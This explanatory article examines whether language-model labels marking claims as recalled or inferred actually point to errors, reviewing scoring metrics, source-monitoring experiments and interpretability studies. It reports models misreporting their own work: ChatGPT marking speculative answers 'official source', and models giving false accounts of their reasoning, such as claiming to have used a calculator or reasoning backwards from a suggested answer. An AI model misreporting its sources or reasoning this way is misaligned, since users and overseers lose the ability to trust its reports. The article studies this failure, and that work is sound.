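# Asking a Language Model to Separate Recalled Claims from Inferred Ones: Do Its Flags Find Its Errors?

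## The request, the reasoning behind it and how a flag is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of their statements are false and read just like the true ones. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer and advises users to verify quotations, data and technical information.

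Checking every statement in a model's answer can take as long as doing the research without the model. To check less, many users ask the model to label each *claim*, meaning a statement that a reader can check by itself, as recalled or only inferred. An instruction to do this is a *split prompt*. Users hope the labels will show them where the mistakes are, but researchers have seldom tested the labels directly. Most of their work measures the percentage a model writes when someone asks how sure it is, so its relevance here depends on how far results about the percentage also apply to the labels.

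### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that computes with them. To set the weights, a developer has the model predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but they improve as training adjusts the weights slightly at a time over millions of sentences. According to OpenAI, the model keeps only the adjusted weights, not copies of the sentences. So a chatbot without a search tool gives the year of a battle by computing a likely continuation of the text, not by looking the year up. For a famous battle, that continuation is usually the right year.

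The model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model processes its whole context, which consists of the user's question, any standing instructions, any attached document or search result, and what it has written so far. It computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats this kind of prediction as the starting point but cautions that the full story is more complex. The choice of token is partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

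Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) calculate the probability of a whole answer in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the context and the tokens already written. For example, an answer made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability of that particular wording, not the probability that the answer is true. If a true statement has twenty equally natural phrasings, each phrasing can have a low probability, while a popular myth in its standard phrasing can have a high one.

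Developers call the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token, pre-training. OpenAI describes a second stage, post-training, as aligning the model with human preferences and making it useful. Following instructions is a large part of being useful, so a chatbot will produce labels when a user asks for them. The model generates the tokens of a label such as "Inference" by the same procedure as the rest of the sentence, and no separate component inspects the claim to choose the label.

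Statements in one answer can have different origins, and nothing in the finished text shows which origin each has. A *recalled claim* reproduces something the model learned in training. An *inferred claim* is derived by the model from other claims, from a document in its context or by reasoning. A *fabricated detail* is a plausible specific, such as a page number, a date or a court case, that the model neither learned nor derived and that fills a gap.

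### The request as people make it

The best-known split prompt is called "Reality Filter". It spread through Reddit, LinkedIn and newsletters, usually with a promise that it stops hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Users paste it into ChatGPT's settings so that it applies to every conversation. Its central rule is that the model must never present "generated, inferred, speculated, or deduced content as fact". Sentences with unverified content must start with one of three labels: [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. When the model cannot verify something directly, it should write a sentence such as "I cannot verify this", which amounts to a request for *abstention*, declining to answer instead of guessing. The prompt also includes the wording of the correction that the model should issue if it breaks the rules.

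The rules conflict with each other. A chatbot with no search tool cannot verify anything directly, so under a literal reading it would have to label every sentence it writes. Another rule requires a label on the entire response if any part of it is unverified, which hides the differences between claims that the reader wanted to see. A third requires a label on certain words, including "prevent", "guarantee" and "eliminates", unless the claim has a source. The word list alone would therefore require a label on an unsourced statement that vaccines prevent measles but not on one that they cause measles.

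Here is an invented answer of the kind that the prompt asks for, to a question about the first ascent of Everest:

> Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit on 29 May 1953. [Inference] Hillary, born in July 1919, was 33 at the time. [Speculation] Hillary probably stepped onto the top first. The two men stayed there for about 40 minutes. The mountain takes its name from George Everest, the surveyor who first measured its height.

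Both labeled sentences are correct. The age follows from the dates, and Tenzing later confirmed in a memoir that Hillary went first. The last two sentences, which have no label, are wrong. The climbers stayed about a quarter of an hour, and George Everest had retired years before his successors worked out the height of the peak. An invented example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an answer can look careful and follow the labeling format exactly while its labels miss every error.

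Tom's Guide's *I test AI tools for a living*, an article on prompts for reducing hallucination, recommends a gentler version of the request, a "structured truth prompt" that sorts an answer into known facts, assumptions and unverified claims, and missing information. Its writer reports seeing far fewer obvious errors since adopting this and similar prompts, but still checks anything important. The website mythos.one offers a labeling prompt much like the Reality Filter and credits it with a 94% reduction in false factual claims, based on its author's own use. Measuring such a reduction would require checking every claim in a set of answers written with the prompt and in a comparable set written without it.

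A user of OpenAI's community forum reported a worse result. The user had asked ChatGPT how to do something in a particular piece of music software and received confident instructions that did not work. Asked whether the steps really belonged to that program, ChatGPT replied that they were an educated guess from similar software. The user then told it to open every answer with either "speculation/educated guess" or "official source". ChatGPT agreed, but in the test that followed it put "official source" on everything, including answers that it later described as speculation. A prompt can evidently produce labels without making them accurate. The user took the later admissions as true, but they were also generated text, written in reply to a leading question, and need checking as much as the labels did.

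Doubts about such self-labeling go back to the first year of ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, observed that OpenAI had been training the model to add warnings to its own answers, but that repeating the same prompt produced the warning only some of the time. Willison proposed that the interface display the warnings instead, in a separate visual style, for certain types of request, such as those for legal precedents. Anthropic's chatbot Claude began to show notices of this sort in July 2023. One notice, that Claude cannot visit links, appeared directly above a made-up summary of a web page that did not exist.

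The Reality Filter has drawn sharper criticism. In *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, Bhargava grants that it sometimes works but argues that this is not good enough, because people will rely on it. The forum post *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research* objects to any labeling of single statements, calling it "another layer of potential mistakes", and suggests that the interface instead show what kind of conversation is under way, such as brainstorming or factual research. The objection is reasonable, because a label is another claim that can be wrong. But whether the labels do harm depends on how often they are wrong and in which direction, which has to be determined by counting.

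### Where a claim came from and how likely it is to be right

The label [Inference] describes where a claim came from, but the reader wants to know how likely the claim is to be false. A split prompt conflates the two, which people who work with evidence professionally have taken care to distinguish.

Linguists call the marking of the evidence for a statement *evidentiality*, and the marking of the speaker's degree of confidence in it *epistemic modality*. WALS's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter in an atlas of the world's languages, makes this distinction. English marks evidence mostly with optional phrases such as "apparently" or "I hear that", but some languages mark it in their grammar. A speaker of Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, chooses among four endings for a verb like "burned", depending on whether the speaker felt the burning, concluded it from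 circumstantial signs, heard about it or has direct knowledge. The second ending, translated as "must have burned", marks a conclusion that may be quite safe. In *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, the linguist de Haan argues that the two notions are distinct, against the common view that one is a kind of the other. Speakers use an evidential to assert what sort of evidence there is, and a modal to evaluate how far they stand behind the statement. In a number of languages, though, an ending that marks indirect evidence also suggests doubt, and a user who reads [Inference] as "probably wrong" is likewise taking a label about evidence as a sign of doubt.

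*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. A separate standard in the directive requires them to explain how uncertain their major judgments are, using a seven-band scale on which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. An analyst can thus present a conclusion as a judgment and still call it very likely. NATO members grade each incoming item for the reliability of its source and the credibility of its information, and they keep the two grades independent so that a good source does not make a bad item seem credible.

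*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *source report* for a language model's own statement of where its answer came from. In its example, one model has just read a document about the capital of France and another has read an irrelevant document. Both answer "Paris", but when asked about the source, the first reports the document and the second reports its own knowledge. Both answers are correct, so the source report carries no information about correctness here. The paper also distinguishes a source report from whether a document supports the answer, since a document may support a claim that the model would have made without it.

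In the Everest answer, whether a claim was recalled or inferred doesn't settle whether it is true. Hillary's age is inferred and correct. A model could have recalled the false statement about George Everest from careless training text, in which case "recalled" would be the honest label. The 40 minutes are fabricated, and a choice between "recalled" and "inferred" doesn't cover fabrication. The Reality Filter does a little better because its [Unverified] label could cover a fabricated detail, provided that the model has some internal signal that the detail is fabricated.

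The Reality Filter puts the label at the start of the sentence, so the model has to produce the label before the claim it describes. Afendulev and colleagues ask for the source report after the answer is complete. Results from one arrangement may not hold for the other.

### The reasoning behind the request

People who share split prompts rarely argue for them at length. The page at mythos.one comes closest, with the remark "When it labels something as inference, you know to double-check." Reconstructed in full, the reasoning needs four premises:

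1. The model can tell its recalled claims from its inferred ones.
2. Errors lie mainly among the inferred claims.
3. The label that the model writes reflects what it can tell.
4. A reader who checks the flagged claims ends up better off.

A *flag* here is any mark a model uses to signal that a claim may be wrong, whether a label, a hedge such as "possibly" or a low confidence score.

A model may not be able to tell which of its claims it recalled and which it inferred. A person who remembers a fact can often remember learning it, but a model's weights hold no record of a reading session. The model has whatever traces its computation leaves while it writes the answer, and these may or may not distinguish a fact retrieved whole from one pieced together. Many claims also don't fit cleanly into either category, though the request assumes they do. When a model writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy,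 it may be reproducing a sentence, generalizing from related drugs, or doing some of both.

The premise about where errors lie can fail even for a model with perfect insight into its sources. Suppose that an answer has 8 inferred claims and 12 recalled ones, and that 2 of the inferred and 3 of the recalled claims are wrong. The model labels exactly the 8 inferred claims as inferred. One claim in four is wrong in both groups, so a reader who checks the labeled claims finds no more errors, on average, than a reader who checks 8 claims at random. If recalled claims had the higher error rate, the labels would direct the reader to the claims less likely to be wrong. A fabricated detail that the model mistakes for a recalled one also adds to the errors among the unlabeled claims.

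A model's flags can also fail to reflect the information it has about whether its claims are likely to be correct. Researchers can often read this information from the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing an answer, or from how consistently it answers the same question when asked many times. This information is an *internal signal*. *Faithfulness* is agreement between that signal and the uncertainty the model expresses, whether or not the claim is true. A model may have a usable signal and still write "official source" on every claim, because training has rewarded assured answers or because it now adds the label as a matter of routine.

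Readers spend some of their checking time on flagged claims that turn out to be right. They may also trust the unflagged claims too much. Someone who would have read the whole answer with mild suspicion might instead check six flagged sentences closely and accept the rest. Whether the flags help depends on how many errors they catch and on what the reader would have done without them.

The user does not need these premises to hold perfectly, but a weakness in one affects those that follow. The label may also track errors without the first two premises, because it reflects the model's confidence. A model could write [Inference] whenever its internal confidence signal is low, wherever the claim came from, much as people say "I think" about things they remember but are not sure of. The label would then be useless as a report of the claim's source but would still mark the doubtful claims, so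 the split prompt would work as a two-step confidence scale.

This fallback is the more promising defense of split prompts, but if the labels help by conveying confidence, the user could ask for confidence directly and get a finer scale. The evidence on stated confidence is mixed, even for plain hedging words. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found these words unreliable as a guide to accuracy, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found them loosely tied to the model's internal confidence. Such studies are relevant to a split prompt to the extent that its labels express confidence rather than report sources.

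### Scoring labels

To score a set of flags, someone has to cut the answer into claims and check every one, flagged or not. Two ratios then capture most of what a reader cares about. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and *flag recall* is the share of wrong claims that are flagged. (This "recall" is a standard term in statistics and has nothing to do with recalled claims.)

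Take an answer with 20 claims, of which 5 are wrong. The model flags 6 claims, and 3 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Flag precision is 3/6, or 50%, and flag recall is 3/5, or 60%. Of the 14 unflagged claims, 2 are wrong, an error rate of 14%, compared with 25% for the whole answer. A reader who checks the six flagged claims finds three errors, while six claims picked at random would contain 1.5 errors on average. The flags are therefore useful, but a reader can't assume that the unflagged claims are correct.

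Neither ratio means much alone. A model that flags all 20 claims has a flag recall of 100%, but its flag precision is only 25% and its flags don't help the reader find the errors. A model that flags a single claim, correctly, has a flag precision of 100% but leaves four of the five errors unmarked. The baseline for flag precision is the overall error rate, here 25%, and the baseline for flag recall is the share of claims flagged, here 30%, because flagging claims at random would produce these scores on average.

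A single answer is also a poor test. If someone placed six flags at random on these 20 claims, at least three would land on errors about 13% of the time. If a user tries a new prompt on one answer, sees three mistakes flagged and recommends the prompt to others, the result may well have been luck.

### Scoring confidence

Labels sort claims into two groups. *Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is more fine-grained because the model, when asked, writes the probability that it is right, such as "80%". Scoring it requires different measures, which assess different things.

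*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that level. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80%, four in five are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define it by sorting $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to their confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

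Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $B_m$, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence of all answers in that bin. A score of zero is perfect. The result depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers seldom justify that choice.

The Brier score, which a meteorologist introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. With $c_i$ for the confidence in claim $i$ and $z_i$ equal to 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the average squared error:

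$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Confident mistakes raise the score the most. Giving a false claim a probability of 95% adds about 0.90 to the sum, while giving it 55% adds about 0.30. A forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, and statisticians call a score with that property *proper*.

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks right claims above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A score of 1 means you would always win, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order counts, so adding ten points to every confidence number leaves AUROC unchanged. A pair with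 equal confidence gets half credit, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies. This convention matters for language models because they tend to repeat the same few numbers. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives ties no credit, so, read literally, it would give a model that never varied its number a score of 0.

If the model writes "75%" beside every one of the 20 claims in the earlier example, and 15 of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it has found none of the five errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy gives zero calibration error, even though right and wrong responses get the same score.

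Another model assigns 50% confidence to the six flagged claims and 86% to the other 14, which matches how often each group is right. A different model also assigns lower confidence to those six claims, but it is overconfident on both groups, with 85% on the flagged claims and 95% on the rest.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every claim | 0.00 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
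| 50% on the flagged six, 86% on the rest | 0.00 | 0.161 | 0.70 |
| 85% on the flagged six, 95% on the rest | 0.17 | 0.204 | 0.70 |

The overconfident model has the worst calibration error and Brier score. It is still more useful for deciding what to check than the model that gives every claim 75%, because it gives its lowest confidence to the claims that most need checking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a system is in use. That seems right for a program that must decide whether to act on an answer when its confidence passes 90%, because the program needs answers given 90% confidence to be correct about 90% of the time. But a reader looking for errors in a single answer first needs to know which claims are more likely to be wrong than others.

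The Brier score mixes both qualities, and a standard decomposition by another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, separates them. The score equals a reliability term, which grows as calibration gets worse, minus a term called *resolution*, plus a constant that depends only on the overall error rate. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. It is zero for the model that writes 75% everywhere and 0.027 for the model with 50% and 86%, which accounts for all of the second model's advantage.

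*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three kinds of confidence: what a model writes, how consistently it behaves, and what can be read from its internal state. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart statistically. These figures pool somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is not clean. Still, anyone who looked only at calibration error would have judged the signals interchangeable, even though the behavioral signal had more than double the resolution of the written one.

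Users cannot look up calibration figures for the chatbot they are using. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each gave results on dozens of ability and safety tests, but none reported calibration.

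## Whether a model can tell what it recalled from what it inferred

A split prompt asks a model to judge where its claims came from. People make similar judgments about their memories every day and often get them wrong. Psychologists call this source monitoring. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives two examples of errors. Someone may remember taking a pill after only thinking about it, or tell a joke to the person they heard it from.

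Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued in their review *Source Monitoring* that people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, using standards that vary with the occasion. People take a memory full of sights and sounds for something that happened, and one with traces of the effort of thinking for something they imagined. They can be wrong because an imagined scene can be vivid and the memory of a real one can fade. The errors discussed in the review include cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one, and accepting details from fiction as facts.

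A language model could label a claim as recalled or inferred in two ways. Recalling a claim might leave a different trace than inferring it, and the label might depend on that trace. Or the model might choose the label that usually goes with that sort of claim, as an outsider could from the text alone. Labels guessed from the text would often be right, since models mostly recall dates and mostly compute sums, but readers would learn little from them that they couldn't guess themselves.

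### What a report of "document" or "memory" depends on

Afendulev and colleagues found a way to separate these possibilities when the distinction is whether an answer came from a document or from the model's own memory. They started from 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and who wrote particular books. The model read a one-sentence document and then answered a question. The document stated the true fact, a false one ("The capital of France is Tokyo"), a fact about something else, or nothing relevant, such as a remark about snow. They told the model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicted the model's own knowledge. After the model answered, they asked for its source, and it chose between "context", meaning the document, and "knowledge". They tested four open models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion weights.

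The experiments depend on the key-value cache. As a model processes a token, it computes two lists of numbers for it at every layer, a key and a value. The model compares each later token with the keys to determine how much each earlier token contributes, and the values are what it contributes. The model keeps both lists in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Their contents depend on all the preceding text, so the word "Paris" in an answer leaves different entries after a document about Paris than after one about snow.

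The researchers considered three explanations for how the model reports the source of its answer. The model might reread the document and check whether the answer is there. It might compare the answer with what it learned in training, and conclude that "Tokyo" must have come from the document because it is wrong. Or it might use a trace that the earlier computation left in the cache.

To test whether models reread the document when asked for their source, the researchers let a model read the false sentence and answer "Tokyo". They deleted the document's entries from the cache, or replaced them with those of an irrelevant fact, and then asked for the source. The reported source changed in 0% of cases on all four models. It also didn't change in the opposite test, where a model answered from memory and the researchers then inserted a document stating that answer. The models could quote the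 replacement documents, so the edits had taken effect.

Next the researchers kept the document the same and changed the trace. They paired runs that had the same question and the same answer, "Paris". In one run the model had seen a supporting document and reported "context", while in the other it had seen something irrelevant and reported "knowledge". They then copied the cache entries for the question and answer from one run into the other. On all four models and in both directions, every report changed to match the run the entries came from. Copying entries from a run of the same type changed nothing. This also counts against the idea that the model just compares its answer with what it knows, because the answer was "Paris" before and after the copying.

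On the two smaller models, the researchers looked for the part of the trace that mattered. They averaged the difference between the value entries from runs with a supporting document and those from runs with an irrelevant one, and then added or subtracted that difference in new runs:

$$d_\ell=\operatorname{mean}_i\bigl(\bar V^{\text{supporting}}_{\ell,i}-\bar V^{\text{irrelevant}}_{\ell,i}\bigr),\qquad V'_{\ell,t}=V_{\ell,t}\pm\alpha\,d_\ell$$

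Here $\ell$ is the layer, $i$ the fact, $t$ the position of the token and $\alpha$ the strength of the change. The researchers computed $d$ separately for the question and the answer. With $\alpha=2$, adding $d$ turned every report after an irrelevant document into "context". With $\alpha=3$, subtracting $d$ turned every report after a false document into "knowledge", even though the answer still read "Tokyo". Random changes of the same size flipped at most 1.1% of reports at these strengths. Directions fitted on some kinds of fact also worked on others.

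These value directions, together with similar ones for the keys, account for almost all of the transplant's effect. When the researchers copied the cache but left the components along these directions unchanged, the share of flipped reports fell from 100% to 1.1% on OLMo and to zero on Qwen. Applying the value directions while the model was still answering switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's version to the remembered one, against the instructions.

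So the report in this setting is more than a guess from the wording. However, Afendulev and colleagues did not measure how often source reports are right in ordinary use. They kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, because each edit needed a known starting point. In most conditions 92 to 100% of runs qualified, which is encouraging, but the documents were one sentence long and the source question was worded only one way. The swaps and transplants gave nearly the same results on Wikipedia paragraphs, again after filtering.

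The researchers leave open whether the trace records that a supporting document was available, that the model used it, or both. When the document contains "Paris" and the model could already identify Paris as the capital without it, the expected report is "context", yet the model may have recalled the answer instead of taking it from the document.

For a split prompt, the larger gap is in the choice of categories, because a claim that the model pieced together from several remembered facts would go under "knowledge", along with the facts themselves. A model could therefore answer this source question perfectly without being able to separate recalled claims from inferred ones.

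### Citations to passages that the model did not use

When a model reports where a claim came from, most users see that report as a citation. Many chatbots search for relevant passages, put them into the context and attach references to the answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Readers naturally assume that a claim with a reference came from the cited passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a model did not use the retrieved passages when answering. They looked for a value, often a year, that appeared both in the model's answer and in the passages. They replaced it with a false value throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model now gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. They discarded answers that did neither. The table gives their results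 on a set of factual questions for six open models, with sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | Claims from memory | Cited, when from memory | Cited, when from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

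The four larger models cited passages almost as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so a citation was almost no evidence of where a claim came from. Because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage, the citations on remembered claims pointed to text that gave a different value.

It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Models relied on the passages less when the false value was more outlandish. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when a date was shifted by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when it was shifted by 120 to 200 years. The measured rate also depends on how the passages are edited. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, some of which still gave the true year, and this roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from memory.

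One result, however, suggests that a model can separate what a document says from what it remembers when the two conflict. In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the passage's value, then, without being asked, added the value it knew and objected that the source seemed wrong. The other five models almost never did this.

Asking for more precise references doesn't remove the problem. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received a text with numbered sentences and had to list the sentences their answer came from. Roughly half of the lists failed verification.

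### Source information inside the model

A model that gives a misleading citation may still have information about the source. When a document and the model's memory agree, the model produces the same text whichever one it used, and *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) argues that no check of the output alone can then tell which it was. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's activations.

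In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier, on the activations of three open models to tell whether a model had remembered a name or read it in a passage. To get examples with a known source, they took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without the passage. They removed the names it could supply, so that the model had to remember them, and left in the names it couldn't, so that the model had to read them.

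The probe scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on macro-F1, which weighs both classes equally. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. A linear probe trained only on Wikipedia also sorted two outside sets of questions with at least 92% accuracy. Only one of these sets came with passages, so the probe might have been detecting whether a passage was present. But when the researchers paired facts the model had already learned with irrelevant passages, the probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. It did much worse, scoring 0.724, when the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words.

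Abbas and colleagues had less success with another signal, the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. With the passages in the context, these probabilities contained no usable information about a claim's source. Comparing them with the probabilities when the passages were absent worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but the comparison mainly showed what the model already knew rather than whether it had used that knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested claims without any passage, yet it had followed the edited passage for 191 of them. Even at the detector's best setting, fewer than half of the claims it picked out had come from memory.

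The two results may be compatible. Brink and colleagues' probe reads activations, which can hold information that never reaches the output probabilities. They trained it on examples in which only one source was available. When both sources were available, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the document, but they had no independent way to check those attributions. It is therefore unclear whether a probe can identify which source the model used in such cases.

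Correctly identifying the source of an answer would still leave many errors unmarked. Brink and colleagues found that a misleading passage raised the error rate by up to about 70% when the model used it in place of its own knowledge. Relying on memory when the answer was in the document raised errors by about 30%. But many answers were wrong even though the model had used the right source. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, and a user who prompts the model to separate recalled claims from inferred ones sees only what it writes.

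### The model's own words and the user's

In a long conversation, a claim may also have come from the user. Psychologists call the ability to tell what one perceived from what one imagined *reality monitoring*. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a human test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The user either supplied a pair of words for the model to copy or supplied only the first word and had the model add the second. The researchers then asked the model who had supplied the second word and how confident it was, on a scale from 1 to 6.

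When the question came immediately after the pair, every model identified all of its own words. This result is less impressive because the word was still in view and the models tended to claim words as their own. Accuracy on words the user had supplied varied widely. The smallest Gemma model got only 47.9% right when the task was spread over several turns. In some failures, a model miscopied the user's word and then claimed the result as its own.

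The researchers then made the test more like the human one by having each model work through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any source questions. Average accuracy fell to 47.6% on the model's own words and was 66.4% on the user's words. Without feedback, most models performed close to chance and tended to credit the user, though the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was a clear exception. People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake imagined words for perceived ones, but they stay well above chance.

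In the delayed test, models' stated confidence was about as high for wrong source judgments as for right ones. When the researchers told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model after each answer whether it was right, its source judgments improved at the shorter list length, but it became more confident in its wrong judgments than in its right ones (AUROC 0.34).

The test used word pairs rather than factual claims, and the researchers left the software's context length at its default, so parts of the longer conversations may have fallen outside the context. Still, the result is a bad sign for prompts that ask a model to separate recalled claims from inferred ones. A model can check who supplied a word if that part of the transcript is still in its context, but the transcript doesn't record which claims the model recalled.

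### Familiar names and missing facts

To label a claim as recalled, a model needs some indication that it knows the fact. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism that partly provides this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a substitute for the model out of more interpretable parts, called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They traced which features led to an answer, then strengthened or weakened those features in the original model to see whether its behavior changed as predicted.

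When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball", but it doesn't name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar people and topics on the Batkin question, the model named a sport at random, sometimes chess.

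The mechanism responds to familiarity, which is a rough sign of knowledge. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and when the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For the less famous Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it declined without any intervention. The Karpathy error looks much like the misattributed familiarity that Johnson and colleagues discuss among the errors of human memory.

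The model gave a real title but fabricated its link to Karpathy, and the signal that should have prevented the answer was weakest because the name was familiar. If the label depends on the same signal, the model would probably present the claim as recalled, and that would be a problem for users of split prompts.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models can report that they have stored something they cannot produce, as people do when a word is on the tip of the tongue. When a model failed to produce a word, the experimenters checked whether it could recognize the word, and let it report either that the word was on the tip of its tongue or that it didn't know it. If tip-of-the-tongue reports reflected stored knowledge, they would be more common for words the model could recognize. They were hardly more common, with an odds ratio of 1.06 (1 means no relation) when the question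 came right after a failed attempt. The models made these reports often in some settings, but the reports didn't track what they knew.

### Accounts of reasoning

The arithmetic case in Lindsey and colleagues is closest to the split prompt's question because it compares a model's account of a derivation with the derivation itself. The model correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The tracing showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out the last digit from a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they yielded 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

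The model described the method of addition taught in school, but there was no sign of that method in the traced computation. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. A conventional explanation can therefore have little to do with how the model got its answer.

Given a split prompt, the model would presumably have labeled 95 as inferred, and most people would accept that. The label could be right even though the model's account of the inference was wrong, but it could be right merely because sums are usually inferred. The answer also rested partly on recall, since the model took the last digit from a memorized table.

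In another example, a model both recalled and inferred an answer in a single pass, so neither category fit it well. Given the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers found that it inferred this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas directly to Austin operating alongside the two steps.

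The reasoning that many models now write before an answer often can't show whether they recalled the answer or inferred it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes three ways such reasoning can help with a factual question. It can make the model's answers more varied, so that the right one turns up on some tries, it can let the model infer the answer, or it can help the model recall it. For example, if the answer to a question about the band Oasis is the Boardwalk, a Manchester music club, the model might infer this from other facts, such as the band's origin in Manchester and the club's habit of booking new bands. Or writing about the band's early days might help it retrieve a fact it had already stored. The written reasoning could look much the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to test separately whether the model has stored the answer.

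The steps a model writes may also have played no part in producing its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model problems involving the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a calculation. In another, the user suggested a final answer, and the model worked backwards from it to an intermediate value that would fit. For the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote matched the steps it took. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) also found that models given the answer in the prompt produced plausible reasoning toward it. A split prompt would encourage a model to label all of these answers as inferred, including the fabricated one.

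These individual cases show that a model's account of its reasoning can be false, but not how often it is. The tracing method gave its developers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

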